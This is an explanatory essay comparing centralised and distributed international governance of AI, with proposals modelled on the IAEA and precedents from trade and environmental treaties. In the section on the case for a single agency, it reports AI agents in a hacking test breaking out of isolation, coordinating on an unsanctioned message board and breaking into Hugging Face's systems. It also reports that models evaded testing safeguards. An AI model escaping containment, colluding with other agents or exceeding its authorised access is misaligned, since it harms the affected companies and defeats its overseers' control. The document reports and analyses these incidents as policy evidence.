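# Centralised or distributed international governance of AI, and the comparison with nuclear control

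## What centralised and distributed governance mean, and what exists today

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules, institutions and understandings through which states jointly manage a technology whose effects cross borders. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People in nearly every country use those models or are affected when something goes wrong. Governments, scientists and the companies disagree about who should write the rules and who should check compliance. Some want a single international agency, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. Others prefer either several specialised bodies or "clubs", small groups of willing states that set rules for themselves without waiting for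 the rest. Still others would leave AI to national governments and the agreements between them.

States can govern AI internationally without creating a new institution. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews only proposals for new bodies, but it lists several alternatives. A state can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, as when foreign firms follow European rules worldwide to keep their European customers. States can also apply existing international law to AI, or give existing organisations new tasks. Maas and Villalobos warn, however, that states have lately tended to extend old norms and organisations to new problems, and that plans modelled on decades-old agencies often underrate how much has changed since.

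### A scale with world trade near one end

Governance of an issue is centralised when one international body holds most of the authority over it. It is distributed when several bodies with different members and mandates deal with the issue and none has authority over the others. Some authors call distributed governance "fragmented". Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) concede in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that these terms carry a judgement, since "decentralised" can sound like praise and "fragmentation" like a complaint.

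They treat centralised and distributed governance as two ends of a scale. World trade is near the centralised end, because most trading states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and accept its common rules, including the duty to treat all fellow members alike. Environmental protection is well towards the distributed end, with hundreds of agreements, many of which have their own members, meetings and secretariats. No rule obliges any of them to defer to the UN Environment Programme when two agreements overlap. An issue can also move along the scale. For decades, a looser general agreement and various regional, bilateral and sectoral treaties governed trade, before these came together in the WTO.

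Political scientists call distributed governance a regime complex once it is dense enough. A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping international institutions on one issue, with no hierarchy among them. Cihon and colleagues require at least three institutions. In 2020 they saw one beginning to form for AI, as the UN's labour, telecommunications, shipping and aviation agencies had each taken up the part of AI that affected their own field. Few of these organisations had AI in their founding mandate, and many had no effective way to enforce compliance.

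How centralised AI governance should be depends on which part of AI is being governed. AI includes self-driving cars, medical software, surveillance and weapons, and a central body need not govern all of them. It could govern only the most dangerous applications, or only compute (the computing power that developers use to train and run models), and leave everything else to the bodies that already handle it. A person can therefore consistently support a single agency for frontier models and several agencies for other kinds of AI.

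### The jobs an international body can do

How much authority one body holds is separate from what that authority is for. Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models, each with a different function. The table pairs each model with a familiar body from another field.

| Model | What such a body does | A body that does similar work |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Assesses the evidence and recommends no policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
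| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Hosts talks and issues informal norms | G20 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns the standards that states apply at home | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Monitors, inspects, licenses or bans | IAEA |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Helps states prevent or contain a crisis | Financial Stability Board |
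| International joint research | Pools money and scientists in one project | CERN, the particle-physics laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Spreads a technology to those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes four models: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a collaborative to widen access to frontier systems, and a joint project for safety research. It combines standard-setting and monitoring in one organisation, whereas Maas and Villalobos separate them.

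The enforcement model in the table combines verification with enforcement in the narrow sense. Verification means checking, by measurement, inspection or records, whether a party keeps its commitments. Enforcement in the narrow sense means imposing consequences on a party that has broken them. An inspectorate can verify compliance without having any power to punish violations.

"An IAEA for AI", the most common slogan in this debate, therefore covers only some of the jobs. Maas and Villalobos list the IAEA mainly as an example of enforcement, because of its inspectors, and also as an example of regulatory coordination. People who use the slogan mostly mean inspection, but the proposals that resemble it differ a good deal. Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI described an authority that would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman would add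 a forensic capability to trace who was responsible for a "rogue" system. Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify whole countries, that national regulators inspect companies, and that countries without a certificate face trade barriers. Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel proposed an "International Agency for AI" that would convene experts and develop tools; Maas and Villalobos count it as a norm-setting body despite its name. None of these plans requires a joint research laboratory, and a scientific panel can exist with or without an inspectorate.

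### Treaties and agencies, binding and voluntary texts

A treaty is a set of rules that states accept as law. An agency is an organisation with staff, some of whom may check whether states follow the rules. In nuclear control, the IAEA is the agency whose staff verify the promises states made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Either can exist without the other. The Biological Weapons Convention outlaws a whole class of weapons and has a small support unit but no inspectors. The first treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, provides for a conference of its parties but no inspectors.

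Only binding texts create legal duties, but whether a text is binding is a poor guide to how much effect it has. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, but Cihon and colleagues recount that its negotiators kept its legal obligations few so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards, is internationally recognised even though nobody can enforce it.

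### The bodies that exist in December 2026

AI now has a regime complex by any of the usual definitions. Its two newest parts are United Nations bodies, a scientific panel and a forum for governments. States promised to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the UN General Assembly settled their design in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI.

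The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to a UN text in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The United States voted against the Panel when the Assembly appointed it. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

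The Panel synthesises existing research. It must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add thematic briefs. Its preliminary report, described in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), appeared on 1 July 2026 and covered seven domains, from the trajectory of the science to child safety. The first thematic report dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi* is accurate, the Panel urged governments to introduce safeguards before the science is settled, which comes close to prescribing policy.

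The resolution gives the Panel no right to companies' data, and the Panel has no dedicated secretariat. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find support for it across the UN system "within existing resources", and encouraged voluntary contributions. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments wanted to confine the UN to administration and logistics, partly because its agencies compete for mandates and money. He compares the Panel with the IPCC, where governments review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, and an assessment takes six or seven years. The Panel works faster and without that approval, but states never agreed on how it should write its rules of procedure. Oweke also notes that four of its 40 members work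 mainly for large American technology companies.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Every government may take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Each meeting produces a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The first session met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a debate on AI. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

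The co-chairs of the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, have the harder task of consulting governments and trying to agree "common understandings" on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership makes the forum legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder. In the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

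Richer states have older venues in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G7, and China belongs to neither. The OECD, a Paris body of roughly forty mostly wealthy market economies, has a large permanent staff and issued non-binding principles on AI in 2019. The G7, seven industrial democracies that meet together with the European Union, has no secretariat. It began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD collects the reports that companies choose to file under this code.

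The AI summits are looser still. They have no charter or permanent staff, so the host decides whom to invite and sets the agenda. Britain hosted the first in 2023, followed by South Korea, France and India. Companies as well as states can make promises at the summits, and several developers signed the Frontier Safety Commitments at Seoul in 2024.

On 9 November 2026, a meeting in Paris produced a voluntary declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models. President Macron later said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By then, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a separate call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. On 23 November, at a summit in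 Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Guterres spoke of compatible national approaches and said he did not want a uniform model, Berliner Zeitung reported.

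Unlike the other bodies described here, the European Union makes law and can fine those who break it. Its AI Act of 2024 applies in all 27 member states and covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. The European Commission's AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in 2025 by the Commission's count, supervises those providers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

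The EU is the only one of these bodies that can inspect a developer against its will. Under the Act, the Commission may demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. The articles on general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, do not mention visits to a company's premises. The UN Panel, the Dialogue, the OECD, the G7 and the summits depend on what companies choose to disclose. The national AI safety institutes surveyed in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) mostly do too. The British institute, for instance, evaluates frontier models but has no statutory power to demand access to them.

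## The case for a single international AI agency

Outside the European Union, the bodies that deal with frontier AI rely mostly on what developers choose to tell them. Supporters of a single agency think this is not enough for the most dangerous models. They argue that the harm crosses borders, that careful developers lose ground to competitors, and that states will not hold back without proof that their rivals are doing the same. They conclude that only an international body with its own technical staff can supply that proof. Someone could accept most of these claims and still reject the agency, so each needs its own evidence.

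### From harm across borders to inspectors

A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others. If something goes wrong, the government whose citizens suffer may have no authority over the developer. The signatories of the voluntary *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of November 2026 (Government.nl, 2026) wrote that the risks of frontier models are global and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. Their wording counts against relying on a single agency as well as a single state.

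Until 2026 much of the argument rested on forecasts. In July of that year, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

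Supporters of an international body now cite such incidents as their reason to act quickly. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), heads of government wrote that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. A University of Toronto professor said that models breaking their isolation during tests had directly prompted a letter from some 400 scientists, according to the Russian-language article *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the signatories, did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that he considers the incidents mainly engineering failures. The break-in is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents. It is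 weaker evidence that one country could not have dealt with the result, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies.

Companies that fear such accidents face a collective action problem, because a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and does little to reduce the danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute, a Californian non-profit, expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if it is built with anything like present methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple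 of years. These are rough figures from 2025, but the argument depends only on the lead being short.

American antitrust law may be another obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called on companies to "pace the frontier" together. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* recounts his warning that this could be illegal unless the US government grants a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accuses four developers of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The newsletter suggests that Washington may have begun to remove this obstacle, since the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 has the signatory companies meet regularly to set safety standards. Washington could do this without an international body, but a waiver would not restrain a competitor in China.

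The obstacle between states is distrust. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Whether inspections would be enough depends on what each government wants. They would be enough for a government that would gladly hold back as long as its rivals did, because it only needs to see that they are doing so. A government that would rather be the only one to press ahead will cheat if it can, so its rivals also need enforcement to deter it. Many advocates of an agency leave enforcement out.

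The UN could not supply the proof at present, because it has no inspectors at the companies that make frontier AI and its Scientific Panel has no right to their data. In September 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, could only encourage experts from the frontier laboratories to engage with the Panel, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

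Some national institutes have the skill to test AI models, but they need permission to access them. According to CNA, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, and lifted the block only in October 2026. The episode makes a treaty right of access look more attractive, but it also suggests how much would depend on Washington agreeing to grant one.

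### What each proposal would let an agency do

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made one of the first prominent calls for an international AI authority. They wrote that it should oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set levels of security. Individual countries would still decide matters such as what an AI is allowed to say.

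Guterres said a month later that he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, which he valued for its technical knowledge and some regulatory powers. He added that only member states could create one. The Pope and several academics also backed the idea that year, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that none of its supporters offered a substantive plan at the time.

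Altman has since called for lighter arrangements. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI and respond quickly as circumstances change. On 2 July, he proposed a "simple framework" in the *Financial Times*, with a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Simon Chesterman and the British computer scientist Wendy Hall replied four days later in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). They thought such a forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but pointed out that Altman's plan did not include the UN.

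Both had served on the UN's advisory body on AI, and they want a blueprint for an independent International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for testing and monitoring models and for reporting incidents. It would also help governments build up their regulators and give states a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. They say it would not license every model.

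Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. A few days earlier, Støre had said that "we" would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that he compared the institution he had in mind to the IAEA.

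The text is more cautious than the comparison with nuclear control suggests. It asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a defined threshold of dangerous capability. "Enable" leaves open whether the institution would do the checking or help others do it, but cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* described a body that sets binding standards and carries out checks itself.

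Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, crossing a threshold would have led to inspections, whereas under the Call it leads to a meeting of governments. The leaders ask companies to handle testing before deployment, and governments and regional organisations to handle the reporting of serious incidents, so neither is a stated task of the new institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and defines no thresholds.

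Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. By November, 32 states had signed. The United States and China were not among the first signatories. Guterres endorsed the request in almost the same words, but by the Bridgetown summit he was asking for something looser.

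The 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published their letter on 13 October. Their proposed body would have a narrower job. According to CNA, it would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists want developers to adopt strict containment without waiting for governments, starting by cutting frontier models off from outside networks (air-gapping), and to accept independent oversight. An advantage of this narrower job is that an outsider can check whether a computer has a network connection far more easily than whether a model is safe in general.

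Four days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue systems. Her claim is weakest for unreleased models, since a developer can lose control of a model during testing, before placing anything on the European market.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, had objected to the Finnish-Norwegian Call for a different reason. He told reporters that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that companies would carry on as before during the years needed to negotiate a global agreement. According to cash.ch, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and existing laws against computer attacks, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. This is a serious alternative for cases like the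 Hugging Face break-in, where American authorities have jurisdiction over both companies. It would help less with a race between governments, because they cannot prosecute each other.

### A draft agency with the power to stop development

Most of these proposals would have an agency supervise frontier AI, but Scher and colleagues would have it stop the advance towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their agreement would ban training runs above a compute limit, require approval for smaller ones and track AI chips. It would also restrict some research, because better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers would have protected ways to report. Penalties would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a project by other means.

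An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance. Other states with power or particular leverage over AI could join the Council later, and the wider coalition would include as many countries as possible. Scher and colleagues argue for a small core because these two countries matter most and an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent. But neither founder could outvote the other, so a dispute between them could paralyse the Council in the very situation it is meant to handle.

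The plan also weakens the claim that only an international staff can supply proof. It relies on intelligence agencies and domestic police to find existing chips, and it makes special provision for the United States and China to verify compliance themselves. The agreement would, however, give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, which no intelligence service can count on having in a rival's territory.

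A related treaty draft stands on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. Its governing body is quite different. If Anyone Builds It's *Article III* would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs:

- **The Conference of the Parties** includes every member state, with one vote each. It meets at least once a year, decides overall policy, oversees the budget and elects members of the Council.
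- **The Executive Council** has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold reserved seats, and the Conference elects the other ten for two-year terms with a fair spread across regions. The Council approves challenge inspections, which are inspections of a suspected violation, by simple majority. It needs two-thirds to appoint or dismiss the Director-General.
- **The Technical Secretariat**, under the Director-General, has divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research.

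The permanent members have seats but no veto. With all 15 members voting, eight votes would approve a challenge inspection even if all five permanent members opposed it. The United States or China could therefore face an inspection it had voted against, which gives the agency more formal power but makes it harder for either country to join.

The draft also addresses the complaint that international bodies are too slow for AI. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the compute limits, the size of the computer clusters covered and the boundaries of restricted research. The changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved them. If the Council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, it would vote. Few governments would readily let one official ban a line of research in their country, even for a month.

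Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI and America's technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. On the last point, they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. They suggest multilateral controls, a narrow mandate and transparency to keep the agency in check. Whether the drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on how likely one thinks extinction is. They regard even a 10 per cent chance as enough to justify the agreement, while someone who shares LeCun's view of the incidents has little reason to accept a halt that lasts decades. They also concede that the political will does not exist and propose starting with measures that build confidence between states.

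### An agency that sets standards and reports

Chesterman and Hall ask far less of states and would begin with different ones. They hope a coalition including Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states could start the work with scientists, civil society and responsible companies. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but should not be able to hold the process "hostage at the outset". Thirty countries can share test methods and train regulators without the two leading countries, whereas a halt is close to useless without them.

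An agency of this kind cannot prove to either the United States or China that the other is holding back, so Chesterman and Hall argue for it on other grounds. They write that most states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI, and that many will import rules and tools they had no say in designing. They also see the main conflict as one between public authority and private companies, and deny that China is the central obstacle. If they are right, governments mostly need help in checking companies, and common standards and better-staffed national regulators would provide much of it. The existing network of national AI institutes already develops shared methods, but Chesterman and Hall argue that a new agency would give it a global base and bring its expertise to poorer countries.

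### Keeping the agency apart from the treaty

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes an international agency with inspectors but does not call for a halt to AI development. His paper describes four institutions that would reinforce one another. National regulators would require companies to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks and submit to independent tests. An International AI Agency would make these national rules consistent and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

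Belfield gives the agency the IAEA's three tasks: developing safeguards, monitoring and inspecting, and spreading the benefits of the technology. The chips agreement is his counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. People who propose "an IAEA for AI" usually don't distinguish the two. Inspectors would find out whether a country meets the standard, and the countries that control chip exports would decide what follows. The pressure to comply would therefore come from those exporting countries, and Belfield thinks it could be considerable. He writes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

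The separation also means that an agency can start before states agree on non-proliferation. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield proposes that the AI agency grow out of the national AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test models and agree on methods, then the AI summits would turn those methods into standards, and trial inspections of data centres would come last. His agency would monitor companies and facilities directly, while the organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed would certify countries, though Belfield calls the difference a matter of degree.

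In September 2024 he counted American reporting duties among the first steps already taken, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025. His fourth institution is also in tension with the second, because China would have reason to doubt that the agency was neutral if the United States and its allies ran the leading AI project and controlled the supply of chips.

Belfield answers three standard criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. One is that states agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replies that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that independent testing will provide evidence on the rest. Testing has since provided some evidence, including the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. But this has not yet brought the agreement Belfield hoped for. Hinton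 and Bengio saw such incidents as a reason for an international body, while LeCun saw them as the result of poor engineering.

He agrees with critics that a finished AI model is intangible software, unlike uranium, but argues that the process of creating it is not intangible. Training at the frontier takes huge and expensive data centres, and he projected that by 2030 a single run could use five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. He admits that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if developers no longer needed so much computing power in one place, either because algorithms improved or because training could be spread over many sites.

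He gives the least space to the charge that the IAEA has failed. He writes that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. His only source for this is Maas and Villalobos, a survey of proposals for AI institutions rather than a study of nuclear inspection.

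## The case for several specialised bodies

Belfield's plan already splits the work between an agency that monitors, domestic regulators that oversee companies, and exporting countries that can withhold chips. Supporters of distributed governance go further and doubt that there should be a central agency at all. They see AI as a collection of problems that involve different risks and need different experts, and point out that existing organisations already deal with some of them. They also expect that several small bodies could start work sooner than one large one, and that if one failed, the others could carry on.

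Klein and Patrick set out this view at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that affects every part of society. They would make existing organisations competent in AI as fast as possible, rather than build one body to set standards for all its uses. The World Health Organization (WHO) had begun developing standards for AI in health, and the IAEA was starting to work on AI in nuclear power and safety. People who know how hospitals fail patients would probably judge a diagnostic program better than a general AI inspectorate would.

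A regime complex also lets governments vary who takes part from issue to issue. Klein and Patrick would include all UN members on some issues, a few capable states on others, and companies as formal members on others. Governments could begin with non-binding texts, since a treaty would be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term. In March 2024, Klein and Patrick thought the search for a single institution had faded, but the calls of autumn 2026 have revived it.

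The argument for specialised bodies is strongest for AI used in a particular field. A frontier model is used in all fields at once, and a developer could lose control of one during testing, before it is used in any field. It is then unclear which specialised body should act. A former OECD chief of staff made this complaint in IPS Journal in October 2026, concluding that no one is in charge when everyone is. The article followed a UN Security Council discussion of the dangers of AI. Because the Council deals with peace and security, the effects on work and inequality were left out, and many members warned it not to intrude on other UN agencies.

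Klein and Patrick accept that a regime complex can leave gaps and duplicate work. They recommend that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset, but their evidence suggests that this would have little effect. The G7, the OECD, UNESCO, the Chinese foreign ministry and the first AI summit had all called for "responsible", "trustworthy" or "safe" AI, but national rules kept diverging.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues regard some duplication as an advantage. They compare AI governance with the internet, where traffic takes another route when a link fails. If several bodies try different approaches, governments can see which ones work. The internet also has no central governing body, and a loose group of organisations, with limited government involvement, sets its protocols and manages its domain names. Kerry and colleagues admit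 that the internet's openness also helped harmful information to spread, and that engineers had to add security later.

The comparison is also limited because internet protocols don't need policing. A company that ignores them cuts itself off from everyone else, whereas a developer that ignores an AI safety standard may get ahead of its rivals. The internet is therefore a good precedent for agreeing on technical standards through many separate bodies, but a poor one for restraining companies that would gain by breaking the rules.

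### Alternatives to the nuclear model

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis (2023) argued for other models in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. They thought highly of the IAEA but believed it worked because of circumstances that AI lacks. Governments created it out of fear of a known danger, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In June 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. They worried that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing to ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups. They also doubted that inspectors could contain software as they contain uranium.

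For commercial products, they prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged release, audits and risk assessments. They also recommend studying the EU's reference laboratory for genetically modified food and the rules on human gene editing. They oppose a nuclear-style inspectorate but would accept an international agency modelled on the IPCC. It could be new or part of the International Telecommunication Union, where governments regularly revise the rules on radio.

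Their point about evidence is now out of date. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is hard evidence that developers can lose control of AI agents, though it does not show a risk to the survival of humanity. The break-in also shows a weakness in the drug-regulator model, because OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, and staged release mainly controls what happens when a product goes to market. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, argues that nuclear history can be instructive even where it does not fit AI.

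### What trade and environmental treaties suggest

Cihon and colleagues tested both positions against the history of international organisations. They found that political power and efficiency favour centralising, but that a central body can be slow and brittle, and that it is difficult to combine strict rules with wide membership. Forum shopping and coordination can favour either approach.

Their best example of what happens without central authority is the effort to protect the ozone layer. Since 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had encouraged industry to replace the chemicals that destroy ozone with hydrofluorocarbons. These refrigerants spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, so carrying out one environmental agreement made it harder to carry out another. No organisation had the authority to settle the conflict. States took almost three decades to amend the protocol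 and gave themselves a long time to implement the change.

The World Trade Organization, by contrast, is powerful enough to influence other fields. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided using trade measures, or even discussing them, for fear of conflicting with its rules. Cihon and colleagues call this a "chilling effect" and count it as evidence of the power that centralisation brings. It is also a reason for caution, because a strong AI agency could similarly make labour or health organisations hesitate to write stricter rules for their own fields.

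A single body also saves money and effort. Poor states and civil-society groups cannot afford to follow hundreds of separate environmental agreements, each with its own reporting duties. Every organisation that works on AI must also compete for scarce machine-learning experts. Attendance at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 supports the argument that a single body makes it easier to take part. If Guterres's count of 111 newcomers is right, most of the world's governments had taken no part in years of debate at the OECD, the G7 and the summits. Supporters of distributed governance can answer that the Dialogue is one body among several, with no authority over the rest.

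Cihon and colleagues give examples of how slow international agreement can be. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. They expect agreement on AI to be especially difficult because a few states have much more at stake than others, and because companies know more about the technology than governments do.

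These figures are weaker evidence about central agencies than they seem. Kyoto belongs to the environmental field, which Cihon and colleagues treat as decentralised, and both tariff rounds took place before the World Trade Organization existed. The later round also had more than six times as many parties and produced a larger tariff cut. The cases do show that agreements among many states take a long time, which is a problem for any global treaty, with or without an agency.

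The article in IPS Journal replies that governments can create a body quickly when they want to. It cites the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. But both have a narrow subject and limited membership, so they support the case for specialised bodies at least as well as the case for a central one.

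A central body may be brittle. One danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Critics accused the WHO of giving companies undue influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. Lobbying is cheaper when one body makes all the decisions. However, Cihon and colleagues point out that powerful states and companies can also send people to every forum in a distributed system, while their critics cannot.

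A central institution may also be unable to adapt. In the 1990s, the International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming how it made rules and who took part. If a flagship AI agency failed publicly, it could discredit better proposals that came later, whereas a regime complex collapses only if all its parts fail together. Cihon and colleagues think good design can make a central institution less brittle, for instance through rules that expire unless states renew them.

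One argument for several small bodies is that if one fails, the others can keep working. How much this helps depends on how they divide the work. If each has its own task, as Klein and Patrick propose, nobody takes over when one of them fails. Another body can step in if their tasks overlap, as Kerry and colleagues prefer, but states then pay for the same work twice. Supporters of distributed governance often claim both the backup and the savings, though they can have only one of these for any given task.

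### Choosing the most convenient forum

When several bodies deal with an issue, governments can forum shop, taking it to the one most likely to decide it as they wish. Developed countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted attempts to deal with it in the UN's trade and development conference and moved it to the World Intellectual Property Organization, then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful cases of forum shopping.

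Weaker parties have sometimes gained from having a choice of forums too. When talks on landmines stalled in the UN forum on conventional weapons, campaigners and some states took the issue elsewhere and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, which bans them. They could not have done this if a single agency had held sole authority.

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. After the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, they moved the negotiations to the OECD. The Global Partnership on AI followed in June 2020 and had 29 members by early 2024. Klein and Patrick wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that it was meant to resemble the IPCC but had not gained comparable authority. It was unlikely to grow much because countries had to endorse the OECD's principles before joining. Changing forums saved the project, but there was no scientific panel on AI under the UN until 2025.

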